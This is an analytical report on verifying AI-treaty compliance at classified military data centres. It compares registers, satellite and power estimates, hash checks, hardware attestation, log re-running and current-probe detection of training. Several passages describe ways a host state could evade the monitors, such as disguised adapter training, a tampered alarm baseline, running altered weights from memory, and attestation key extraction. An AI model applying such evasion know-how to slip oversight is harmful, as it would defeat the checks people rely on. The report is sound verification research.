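Budget documents show what a government plans to build. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* reports that the Pentagon requested $29.5 billion for an "AI Arsenal initiative" in fiscal 2027. The money would pay for hardened data centers at several sites and a first set of processors for them. The buildings would be accredited as Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIFs), which are approved for closely held intelligence. The Pentagon evidently wants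 to own classified computing in addition to what it rents. But the request doesn't guarantee that the data centers will be built, and at least some of the money was to come from mandatory funds that Congress had not yet approved.

Court filings have been the best public source so far, because each side can challenge the other's account. Anthropic's lawsuits established the month the Pentagon began using Claude Gov and who tests each new version. This record exists only because Anthropic and the Pentagon had a public dispute. OpenAI, Google and xAI have had no such dispute, and much less is known about their models.

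Requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to US government records, are slower and can be expensive. The Intercept had to sue, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, to get its 400 pages on the Pentagon's contracts with four AI companies. It published its findings 14 months after the original contracts, which dated from July 2025. OpenAI's amendment for classified networks took about seven months to become public, and a developer may replace its leading model twice in that time.

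Outsiders know that OpenAI's agreement has an oversight section, which is redacted, only because of the contract pages The Intercept reported on. The Intercept's reporting on those pages does not give a model version, a number of copies or a site. The government redacted the descriptions of what it was buying under later versions of the contracts, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Only one contract in the set concerned deployment on classified networks.

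A released document can also be misleading. The Pentagon released text about "minimal refusal rates" and later disowned it. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, told The Intercept there might be "some stray voltage" between the released papers and the signed contract. He promised a full account of the error, then stopped replying.

The US Freedom of Information Act bars US intelligence agencies, including the NSA, from releasing records to foreign governments and international governmental organisations, so an international agency would depend partly on requests filed by journalists and campaigners. It would also learn far more about the United States than about China, where newspapers cannot sue the army to obtain its contracts.

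### A register of releases

A more precise source would be each developer's register of every release of weights to the host of a classified network, but no developer publishes one. The declarations discussed in the previous section would have to rely on a similar record, since a government can only report what the developer has recorded.

Each entry in the developer's register would give the model version, the hash of the files, the date and the recipient, but no prompts or information about operations. The developer would keep the register outside the classified network, so an inspector could read it without using a classified machine.

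The developer can make such a register hard to rewrite without the agency noticing by including in each new entry a hash of the entry before it, and sending the agency the hash of the latest entry every week. The hash is a short string that reveals nothing about the contents. If the developer later changes or deletes an old entry, every hash after it changes too, and the register no longer matches what the agency holds. This method does not detect a release that the developer never entered.

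The agency would look for omissions by comparing the register with other records, such as the host's receipts and the developer's logs of large file transfers. It could also use public records. According to news reports in April 2026, the NSA was deploying Anthropic's Mythos. If Anthropic's register had shown no release of Mythos to any government host, the agency could have asked why.

A register would also have resolved several uncertainties in the inventory of deployments, including which OpenAI models Microsoft's top secret cloud offered in January 2025 and how many sets of weights have been called Claude Gov.

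A developer's register of transfers can miss classified deployments when another company resells its models. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models in its commercial cloud, so it presumably had the weights before it installed any of them on a classified network. OpenAI may have made one ordinary release to Microsoft, which then carried the files across the air gap itself. In that case, OpenAI's register would correctly record the release to Microsoft but not mention a classified network. Requiring cloud companies to record their own transfers as well might help, but their records of what crossed the air gap are probably classified.

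The register would not show what happened after delivery. The host can make more copies, and a contractor can fine-tune the weights or load an adapter, while the developer has nothing to record. Compressing the model to 4 bits would change its hash and could set off a false alarm. A developer could prevent some of these alarms by also registering the hashes of common compressed versions.

Open weights would escape the register, as they would escape the declarations, and so would models that a government trains for itself.

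A register would be good evidence of which closed models a developer had supplied, and a reference copy could be used to check whether anyone had altered them. The register would cost little, since developers must already keep most of this information to run their businesses. The main obstacle is probably that a government may regard the delivery itself as secret and forbid the developer to record it anywhere an inspector could see.

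### Data centers, power and chips

In fall 2025 Amazon announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on data centers for US government customers, starting construction in 2026 and adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity. It did not say how the total would be split among its top secret, secret and GovCloud regions. GovCloud is unclassified, so the classified share could be small or most of the total.

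Microsoft wrote in December 2025 that it had put Nvidia's H200 accelerators in its secret and top secret clouds, but it did not say how many in total. A customer can start with one machine containing eight accelerators and scale up to thousands.

The number of places that could hold a frontier model is also growing. In June 2026 Amazon opened its secret cloud to defence contractors' own classified work, with Northrop Grumman as the first customer, and the agency that runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories set up a cloud with Amazon for secret nuclear data. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, plans to offer its platform inside SCIF-accredited data centres for both training and inference. People may therefore come to train large models on classified networks, which would matter a great deal to an agreement that capped training.

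Companies do not generally publish the addresses of their classified regions, but large data centers are hard to hide. The research group Epoch AI keeps a public directory of large data centers. According to its *Methodology*, its analysts look for three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment on the roof or beside the building (usually rectangular units with fans on top), rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

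The analysts then count the cooling units, measure the fans and work out how much heat the equipment can remove. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so this gives the approximate power of the computers. At one of Google's buildings in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The water flow in a local permit implied about 212 megawatts.

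Most estimates are less exact. Epoch AI expects its estimates of computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, and estimates based on the specifications of cooling equipment can be off by up to a factor of two. Misidentifying the equipment can cause larger errors. Analysts once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and arrived at an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size.

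Amazon is one of the main hosts of classified networks, and its standard data center, which can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium accelerators, has no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI can recognise these buildings, and found some in Mississippi by comparing them with a known Amazon site in Indiana, but it cannot use its cooling model to estimate their capacity. Its analysts have to rely on permits for the backup generators and on what Amazon discloses.

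Satellite images are most useful for checking claims about construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* followed a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its developer announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but images from that month showed that parts of the foundation were still missing. An agency could check Amazon's government expansion in the same way. But once a building is finished, its exterior changes very little, and cars in the car park show only that people are on site.

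Satellite images cannot show whether a building is classified or which company's models are inside. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says satellites probably cannot distinguish AI data centers from other data centers. Infrared images may show whether a site is operating, because the temperature of a busy data center stays fairly steady all day.

Electricity records are another check on large sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, suggests that states could share these records more readily than other intelligence because they are less sensitive. The records are less useful where a site generates its own power. Wilkins (2026) reported in *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* that in November 2026 the Army offered developers land at nine bases for commercial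 data centers and said it would reject any proposal without a power plant. A utility might have little to report about such a site, although the power plant would be easy to photograph. Nothing in the offer shows that the data centers would do classified work.

An agency could also use chip sales to check for sites that the images have missed. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. They think more could be traced with effort, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for, which would limit the size of any hidden cluster. But a chip in a classified region counts as traced if Amazon or Microsoft owns it, even though the sales figures would show only that the company had bought it, not which of its buildings it went to.

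### From 100 megawatts to a limit on training

Suppose satellite images and permits show a site with a total power capacity of 100 megawatts. Some of that goes to cooling and other equipment, so Epoch AI divides the total by 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, which leaves about 83 megawatts for the computers, and by 1.4 for others, which leaves about 71.

The next step is to estimate the power needed for each accelerator, including its share of the server and network. A server with eight H200s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.28 kilowatts per accelerator. Adding Epoch AI's 14% for networking and other computing equipment raises that to 1.45 kilowatts. Nvidia's newer GB200 system uses chips rated at 1.2 kilowatts each, and multiplying by Epoch AI's combined factor of 1.74 gives 2.09 kilowatts.

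At 8-bit precision, which developers commonly use for training, an H200 can perform at most about 2 × 10^15 operations a second, and a chip in a GB200 system about 5 × 10^15. The figures in the table come from multiplying these speeds by the 2.6 million seconds in a 30-day month. An "H100-equivalent" is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, which has the same peak speed as an H200.

| | H200 | GB200 |
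|---|---|---|
| Power per accelerator | 1.45 kW | 2.09 kW |
| Accelerators on the site | 49,000–57,000 | 34,000–40,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 49,000–57,000 | 86,000–101,000 |
| Most operations possible in a month | 2.5–2.9 × 10^26 | 4.4–5.2 × 10^26 |
| At a more realistic 30–40% of peak speed | 0.8–1.2 × 10^26 | 1.3–2.1 × 10^26 |

The GB200 column works out at about 1,210 H100-equivalents per megawatt of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 1,019,000 H100-equivalents. The site has 824 megawatts, which gives a similar ratio of about 1,240 per megawatt. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has only about 790 per megawatt, so a classified region full of Amazon's own chips might fall between the two columns.

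If the power figure came from satellite images alone, the observer should also allow for Epoch AI's factor of 1.4, which raises the highest ceiling to about 7 × 10^26 operations a month. An agency that wanted to be sure not to underestimate a site would use this figure.

How useful the limit is depends on the agreement. The four proposals with strict training limits in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison set them between 10^24 and 10^27 operations. At realistic speeds, the example site would take between 5 and 13 months to reach 10^27, so inspectors would have time to notice the site and ask what it was for. It could pass 10^24 in less than ten hours, so a treaty with that limit would need continuous monitoring inside the building.

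The ceiling will also go out of date as chips improve. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that the site will have 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028, nearly twice as many per megawatt as the GB200 figure. An agency would have to recalculate the ceiling whenever a site replaced its hardware, but new servers inside a finished building might not be visible from above.

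The same method gives a rough idea of the government's plans. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power. At that price, Amazon's $50 billion would buy 1.3 gigawatts, the same capacity Amazon announced. At the ratios above, that would power between 1.0 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, spread over several sites. Colossus 2, the data center with the most computing power in Epoch AI's directory, has 1.1 million. The Pentagon's $29.5 billion would buy at most about 780 megawatts, and probably much less, because hardened buildings cost more. Both projects could support frontier-scale training if their owners used them for it.

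### The sites that satellites miss

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite images can be used to reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. They base this on one test in which an image-classification program recognized every data center above that size and missed the four below it. The sample is small, and an intelligence service with better cameras may do better. But the limit is credible because a 10-megawatt site has large cooling towers that look odd on a building of its size, while a 1-megawatt site can use the kind of chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets.

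Even a site just under 10 megawatts could do about 10^25 operations in two to three weeks. An agreement that set its limit at about 10^25 operations could not rely on satellites to find every violation.

All this assumes that nobody is hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might conceal a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could in principle run 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, but large training runs need many hands-on repairs, which are extremely hard to do there. Repairs would be much easier in a disused mine. The digging might look like ordinary civil engineering, although the finished site might be easier to detect than one under water.

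Running a model needs no such effort. An installation of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre shipping container and looks like any other air-conditioned container. It draws about 100 kilowatts, and millions of ordinary businesses each draw a similar amount.

The deployment imagined earlier, with 12 servers spread over three regions, would have 96 accelerators. If these were H200s, the 12 servers together would draw little more power than that one container. A single server would draw about a tenth as much as the container, or about as much as a few electric ovens, and it could sit inside a data center that the agency already knew about. Satellites could not detect it, even with better cameras.

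An agency can use satellite images and chip sales to show that a country probably has no undeclared site above a certain size, but not to show that the country has removed a model or that a network has only the permitted number of copies.

### Whistleblowers and intelligence services

People inside a programme can reveal things that photographs from above cannot show. American aircraft had photographed Israel's nuclear site at Dimona since the late 1950s, but the pictures of its underground plutonium plant came from Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician, who gave them to The Sunday Times in 1986. Israel imprisoned him for 18 years.

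Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include protections for whistleblowers. For a classified network, those protections would have to override national secrecy law, because the agency could not protect an analyst from prosecution at home. States joining the agreement would have to change their laws, and they would probably resist this almost as strongly as inspections.

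Developers' employees, many of whom have no security clearance, may be a more realistic source. An engineer who prepared weights for a military host and later noticed that the release was missing from the register could report the omission without knowing anything about the network. An agreement could protect such reports with much less risk to secrecy. They would help an agency establish which model was supplied, but not how it was used.

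Intelligence services may already know something about one another's classified networks, but the most useful information is the least likely to reach an international agency. A service that had broken into a rival's network and found the name of a model there would risk losing its access if it shared the name. It would be more willing to share a satellite image, but the agency could buy a similar one.

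The IAEA's nuclear inspections show both the value and the danger of such help. In a closed session in February 1993, the United States showed the IAEA's board satellite photographs of two suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea. The board then backed a demand for access, which North Korea refused. Ten years later, the IAEA received documents about alleged Iraqi attempts to buy uranium from Niger and established within weeks that the documents were forgeries.

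In 2008 the IAEA questioned Iran about alleged work on nuclear weapons, using documents from other states, but it did not have permission to give Iran copies of many of them. Iran called the allegations fabricated, and the public had no way to judge whether they were. Any accused state could respond the same way to a secret report about an AI model.

An international AI agency should treat information it cannot publish as a reason to investigate, but never as the only basis for finding a breach. It could buy new satellite images, check the register, or ask the state a question broad enough to protect the source. It could also brief member states in private if the supplier of the information agreed. Under this rule, the agency would fail to prove some real violations, but without it, a state could use forged or selective intelligence to get a rival condemned.

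The rule would work fairly well for a hidden training site, because a tip about a large building can lead to a photograph that everyone can examine. A tip about a copy of Claude on one server in a secret building would seldom lead to a second source outside the network, so the agency might believe the tip but have nothing it could show others.

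## What can be verified with access to the site

No agency can currently require a state to admit inspectors to a classified data center or to declare which models run there, so the state would have to accept both by treaty or volunteer. If it did, inspectors could learn far more inside than from any satellite, provided the two sides could agree on which instruments to use.

The host needs to be sure that no secret leaves the building, while the inspectors need to know that nobody has rigged the instrument or given it the wrong thing to measure. Each side has reason to distrust equipment supplied by the other, because the inspectors' device could be used for spying and the host's could be a fake.

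### A device that shows only pass or fail

Nuclear inspectors have worked for decades on how to verify material without learning the secrets it could reveal. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA ran the Trilateral Initiative, a project to let the IAEA monitor plutonium from the two countries' weapons programmes. Some properties of the material were secret, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers to help other states build weapons, so the inspectors could not read the measurements directly. Shea's *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001) described the aim as a measurement that gave inspectors no possible access to design secrets but still gave the IAEA credible, independent assurance.

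The experts first looked for a measurement that could not reveal anything secret. They found none, according to *The Trilateral Initiative*, a later account by Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project. They settled on an information barrier instead. Detectors behind the barrier take a full measurement of the object, and a computer compares the readings with limits that are not secret. The inspector sees only "pass" or "fail".

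The device had to check whether a sealed container held plutonium, whether there was at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240 (typical of weapons material), and whether the mass was above a minimum that the parties had agreed for that site. The group deliberately left out a check of whether the object was a warhead or part of one, because that would have put far more secrets at risk. A pass would therefore have shown that the container held weapons-grade plutonium, but not that anyone had dismantled a weapon.

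The United States paid for the device, and VNIIEF, a Russian nuclear weapons institute, built it and demonstrated it in 2009 (Smith and Macarthur, 2019, *AVNG*). The developers tested it on reference samples of Russian plutonium. Such samples help inspectors trust the device, because someone who knows what is in a sample can check that the device gives the right answer. The Russian design relied more on software to control its output than earlier American designs had, which probably gave inspectors more to check.

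By 2009 no agreement existed for using the device. Russia and the United States had nearly agreed on a model text in November 2001, but the Bush administration did not support the disarmament agenda that included the initiative, and Putin's government was less supportive of it than its predecessor had been. A separate plutonium deal between the two countries had already drawn attention away from it. In 2002 the parties declared the work a success and left each state to make its own arrangement with the IAEA. The working group reported finding no technical problem that would prevent inspections. Shea had an interest in that conclusion, but the later demonstration supports it.

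The initiative also planned for managed access, with inspectors entering the plutonium conversion plants once a year to check that no warhead parts were accumulating and that nobody had made an undeclared opening in the walls. The experts thought these plants would have to be built to plans that both sides had agreed on. Existing classified data centers were built to plans that no rival approved.

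Inspectors on a managed visit to a data center could still learn how much computing capacity the site had and how data left it. They could count racks and follow every cable to the wall while the host kept them away from screens and users. But yearly visits would be much less effective for models than for plutonium, which moves slowly and in guarded containers, because an administrator can delete a model and restore it within a day.

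The AI counterparts of the plutonium device are mostly proposals and laboratory experiments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* sorts them into six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own. The first uses security features in the chips. The second intercepts data passing between chips, and the third uses sensors that measure, for example, electric power. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services.

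### Comparing fingerprints of the weights

A hash suits an information barrier because it identifies a file without revealing its contents. The inspectors would bring the hashes that developers had entered in a register of releases. The inspectors and the host would agree on a short hashing program, and both would read its code. The inspectors would then choose a server, and a technician from the host would run the program on the weights file. The screen would show "match" or "no match".

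They could test the program first on an open model such as Llama, whose hash anyone can compute, and then on a copy with one number changed. The two models would serve the same purpose as the reference samples of plutonium. A server that reads and hashes two gigabytes a second needs a little over eight minutes to check a one-terabyte model.

The check puts only the model's name at risk, and the host can protect that too. If the program stores the hashes of all permitted versions and shows only whether the file matches one of them, inspectors learn that the model is permitted but not which model it is. This would be enough to verify an agreement that only banned certain models.

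Hashing is a mature technique that software companies routinely use to check downloads. However, a matching hash does not show that the host is running the file that was checked. A host could keep the developer's original on disk for inspectors and run an altered copy from memory, or load an adapter that leaves the original file unchanged. An honest host could also fail the check if it had compressed the weights. Comparing hashes can therefore reliably show whether one file on one machine is identical to the developer's original, but not how the model is used.

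### Statements signed by the chip

Hardware attestation lets an inspector check which model a server has loaded. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the hardware. When the server starts, a protected part of the hardware computes the hash of the weights. The inspector sends a random number, and the hardware uses its key to sign the hash and the number together. The random number proves that the response is not a recording of an earlier one, and the manufacturer's certificate proves that the key belongs to a genuine device. The inspector then compares the signed hash with the registered one.

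*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design that hashes the base model and its adapter together, so an undeclared adapter would show up. The hardware computes the hash once, at startup, and uses it for every later statement. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes hashing the weights on the accelerator, which avoids slow transfers to the main processor and makes it practical to repeat the check while the model is in service.

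Attestation is part of confidential computing, a set of features that keep data encrypted except inside protected hardware. Nvidia already sells accelerators with these features. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that the features slow an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by less than 7% and a 70-billion-parameter one hardly at all. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) describes a demonstration by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined, in which code that all sides could inspect ran on private data from several organisations. Harack thinks the approach is probably good enough to begin checking commercial models.

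Verification is much harder at a classified site, because the government being inspected controls the building. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains that engineers designed processors' attestation features to stop attackers who work through software. A government can open the server and attach probes to it. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack in which equipment costing less than $1,000 reads a server's memory traffic and recovers the keys that Intel and AMD processors use for attestation. A state could presumably mount a stronger attack. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) adds that attestation gives no protection against a provider who controls the whole attestation system, and a government with its own air-gapped cloud comes close to having that control.

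Inspectors would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. A Chinese inspector in a Pentagon data center would have to trust keys issued by Nvidia, an American company, and an American inspector in China might have to trust Huawei's. Examining the chip would not remove the need for trust, because nobody can check the full structure of a leading-edge chip without destroying it (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025, *Verification for International AI Governance*).

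Scale may be a third obstacle to attestation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates attestation as needing more research before governments could rely on it, partly because confidential computing did not yet cover jobs that run on many accelerators. A trillion-parameter model needs several. However, that objection rests on an older source, and Nvidia had said its next generation of chips would support such jobs.

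Attestation would let inspectors verify more than any other method here if it worked against a determined host. They could check which model was running and whether anyone had altered it. If every accelerator on the site had to sign a statement, they could also count the running copies, though the count would reveal how heavily the military relied on the model. Attestation would not show what anyone used the model for.

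Harack and colleagues also consider models inside weapons and other mobile devices. Inspectors would watch the host load an approved model onto the device, which would encrypt the model with its own key. They would record a fingerprint of the encrypted model and could later check the device, or even its wreckage, against it. Harack and colleagues know of nobody who has built the hardware for this, and they roughly guess that it would take several years.

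### Re-running logged answers

If the host keeps a log of prompts and answers, inspectors can test whether the declared model produced the answers. They choose log entries at random. A machine that both sides trust then runs the prompts through a reference copy of the model and compares the results with the logged answers.

Two runs of the same model on the same prompt can give different answers even when the operator has not tampered with either. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends partly on how many requests the accelerator is handling at once. In one experiment, 1,000 runs of the same prompt produced 80 different answers.

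*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) measures the differences between the host's and the inspector's outputs and allows for them. A model usually picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, but the inspector can repeat the picks by starting from the same random seed as the host. When they shared a seed, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method could distinguish a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens, or roughly 200 words.

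*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) removed most of the remaining uncertainty by showing that a model's results can be repeated exactly if the host records the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, the way the model is split across chips, and the number of requests in each batch. Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates the rounding of Nvidia accelerators. For one of the main building blocks of a 4-billion-parameter model, it exactly matched the results of four types of accelerator. An inspector would therefore not need the same hardware as the host.

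Some software for compressed models adds numbers in an unpredictable order, which can prevent results from repeating exactly. A version of Kimi K2 was the only model in Cankaya's tests whose results did not repeat exactly. The tests covered only inference, so they do not help an inspector check a claim about training.

This method exposes the most sensitive material, because the trusted machine has to read secret prompts. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data center that the parties would build and guard together. The host would take its secret records into a building that a rival had helped design. There, a program that both sides had inspected would run the comparison, and only the result would leave. Nobody has built such a data center, and Harack and colleagues say it is not yet clear that anyone can.

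Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs, would remove the need for the neutral building, but they are currently far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would need about 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving.

Re-running also doesn't reveal answers that the host left out of the log. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway designed to prevent such omissions. It would sit on every data cable between the computers and the outside world, hash everything that passed, and send only the hashes to the inspectors. The host would have to keep the original data and produce any piece the inspectors later picked. Passive splitters in the optical cable would let the host confirm that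 the gateway sent out only hashes.

The gateway exists only as a design, though Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. They designed it for companies that serve outside customers. It would suit a classified cloud in one respect, because the site already has few outside connections. But the design also requires physical monitoring of the building to stop anyone carrying data out on a drive, and it does not cover undeclared sites.

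### Telling training from ordinary use

An agreement that let the military run models but not train them would need a way to tell the two apart. Training shows up in a chip's electric current because the chip periodically stops processing text to update the weights. Researchers published several tests of this in the second half of 2026.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 accelerator. Their program used five seconds of data to distinguish training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, including for models it had not been trained on. They also disguised training in four ways. The program detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, even when it had not been trained on the disguise in question. The fourth hid short bursts of adapter training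 among ordinary inference. The program detected this only 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, but at least 98% of the time after they added a rule for spotting weight updates.

The disguise that was hardest to detect involved adapter training. It was also the most relevant to classified networks, because a military user there would be far more likely to train an adapter than a new frontier model. The disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69%, but a team that needed only a small adapter could probably accept the delay.

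In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current drawn during permitted work and flagged anything different, rather than teaching a program what training looks like. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The test used one accelerator and a model of only 168 million parameters.

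When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28-minute recording that set the alarm threshold, the monitor stopped detecting one kind of hidden training, without any sign of a fault. Testing the monitor with ordinary training did not reveal the problem, because it still detected that. A host who could slip 90 seconds of training into the recording on the first visit could therefore hide that kind of training on every later visit.

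If every chip had the same rate of one false alarm per 8.8 hours, a modest deployment of 12 servers, with 96 accelerators in total, would also produce about 11 false alarms an hour. That rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single alarm, but inspectors would clearly need a quick way to dismiss most alarms without looking at secret work.

The probe could also leak secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals of this kind to recover model weights and reconstruct users' text. A security officer would be right to treat a device that samples a top secret server's current ten million times a second as a possible spying device. An information barrier would help by sealing the probe and its computer in a box that showed only "training" or "no training".

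A power meter for the whole building would reveal much less. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that a meter taking two readings a second could detect the rhythm of a large training run, which repeats about once a second. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the method still detected at least 87% of the disguised runs over a day. In small-scale experiments, the disguise required 1.9 to 3.7 times as much computing to get the same result.

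These results are promising for verifying a cap on frontier training, although they come entirely from simulated data. They don't help detect fine-tuning, because the simulated data center ran several small training and fine-tuning jobs in the background even when it was complying, so the method treats such jobs as normal. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (2026) derives an upper limit on how much computing a site could hide given its power record. At a large site, even a small margin of error could be enough to hide a server or two.

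Network traffic could also reveal training, because accelerators working on the same run must constantly exchange updates. However, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists analyzing this traffic as an unsolved problem. Adapter training can also fit on one server, and when it does, there is no traffic between servers to intercept.

### How many servers to check

Checking every server in a large data center might take weeks, so inspectors would probably check a random sample. Suppose a site has 1,000 servers, 10 of them run an undeclared model, and the inspectors check 100. The probability that they miss all ten is 900/1,000 × 899/999 × … × 891/991, or about 0.35, so they have about a 65% chance of finding at least one. To raise that to 95%, they would have to check about 260 servers.

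| Servers running the undeclared model | Chance of finding one by checking 100 | Chance by checking 260 | Servers to check for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 95% | About 260 |
| 3 | 27% | 60% | About 630 |
| 1 | 10% | 26% | 950 |

The Trilateral Initiative's experts chose their sample sizes to detect a change of about 1% of the monitored stock, or 10 servers in 1,000. That is sensible for plutonium, since diverting 1% of a stock yields only 1% of the material. But a single server can run an entire frontier model, so the bottom row of the table is more realistic for a host who wants to hide something.

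The arithmetic also assumes that the inspectors choose the servers themselves and that the host has no time to move the model once it knows the choice. Moving a one-terabyte model between servers can take less than a minute. With reliable attestation, all 1,000 servers could provide signed statements at the same moment, which would avoid both the sampling and the delay.

Inspectors who check only declared servers cannot detect a copy at an undeclared site, even if they check all 1,000.

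Sampling works better for logs, where the numbers are larger. By Cankaya's formula, checking 3,200 randomly chosen records gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record if one in 1,000 is false, however many records there are. Cankaya's figures suggest this would take only about 30 ordinary server processors running for a day, including the extra work of imitating an accelerator.

### Could Claude Gov's risk scores be sampled?

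The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Claude Gov's monitor already keeps risk scores. An inspector might get a useful record from these scores without installing anything new.

The scores are only numbers, so the inspectors could take the complete list, but they would need to sample it to check that the host had not changed any. The host would first send the agency a hash of each day's log, so that it could not edit the log later without detection. The inspectors would then pick entries at random, and a trusted machine would rerun the monitor on the stored prompts and show only whether the scores matched.

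Checking a random sample of entries would catch widespread falsification but could easily miss a few important changes. Suppose users send a million prompts in a day and the host lowers the scores of 100 before it sends the hash. Inspectors who checked 3,200 entries would have only a 27% chance of finding at least one of the 100, and they would have to check about 30,000 for a 95% chance. The host would also have to keep the prompts along with the scores, and let a machine it did not fully control read them.

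Even an honest list would only partly show how the model was used, because a prompt could break a treaty without the monitor scoring it as risky. The scores could help inspectors choose questions for interviews with administrators and the integrator's engineers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes interviews as fairly easy to arrange but of uncertain value, since they depend on how well people lie. Few people would have to lie about a small deployment, because it needs few people.

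### Would military sites defeat it?

In the most optimistic detailed assessment, Harack and colleagues conclude that states could verify rules on data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. A crash programme for a few important sites might take about a year, and a more robust system one to three years. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including that armed forces will use AI in secret and that treaties may have to cover those uses.

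*Verifying International Agreements on AI* is more cautious about the technology. It concludes that states could eventually verify compliance in several independent ways, but that until researchers make substantial progress, a cheat could probably get around the chip features, network taps and sensors. It covers only activities that occupy thousands of advanced chips for months. Small deployments could fall within the sensors' margin of error, and only the chip features and network taps might detect them.

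*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that states might subvert chip monitoring, or merely suspect one another of it, and that suspicion alone could ruin the system. They would then have to show each other everything their chips were doing, or switch the chips off and let rivals confirm it. Sceptics could apply this argument to military sites, since neither option would be acceptable for a network in daily military use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which calls for strict controls on AI, also doubts that current chip security would withstand an attack by a state.

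Harack concedes much of this. Writing alone in 2026, he warned against assuming that confidential computing can protect state secrets, because its designers did not plan for attacks by great powers. The 2025 assessment likewise found near-term methods less suitable for armed forces than for civilian AI, and expressed hope that several more years of work would close the gap.

The optimists are probably right about large training sites. These sites are few and conspicuous, metering their power exposes little sensitive information, and a government wanting to prove its restraint could design new ones for inspection. The sceptics have the stronger case at present on models in everyday use on classified networks. Most of the instruments cannot detect a dozen servers, the strongest methods require a machine to read secret prompts, and the host physically controls the hardware meant to monitor it.

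Harack and colleagues suggest putting AI computers in containers to get around part of this problem. Inspectors would examine and seal a container, and the military would then move it to a secret location while monitoring continued. The agency could still check the model without learning the location, but it would have to give up one of its four questions to answer the others. Harack and colleagues describe the idea as understudied.

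The Trilateral Initiative suggests that even a few years may be optimistic for secret sites. Thirteen years passed between its start and the demonstration of a device that gave yes-or-no answers to three questions about an object that never changes. Political support ran out long before the engineering was done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes substantial political will from the start, and Harack and colleagues make their forecast conditional on that will.

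The table shows what each method could establish at a declared site if it worked as its designers intend.

| Method | Which model? | Where, and how many copies? | Altered since handover? | What for? | Main secret at risk | Maturity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the stored file | Yes, if registered | Only on the machines checked | Yes, for that file | No | Model version | Mature, but the running model may differ |
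| Hardware attestation | Yes | Running copies, if every chip reports | Yes | No | Model version and scale of use | On sale, but not secure against a state |
| Re-running logged answers | Yes, for logged answers | No | Yes, for logged answers | Only if someone also reviews the prompts | Prompts and answers | Works in experiments; no neutral site exists |
| Hashing all traffic | No | No | No | No, but it makes the log harder to falsify | Volume of traffic | Design only |
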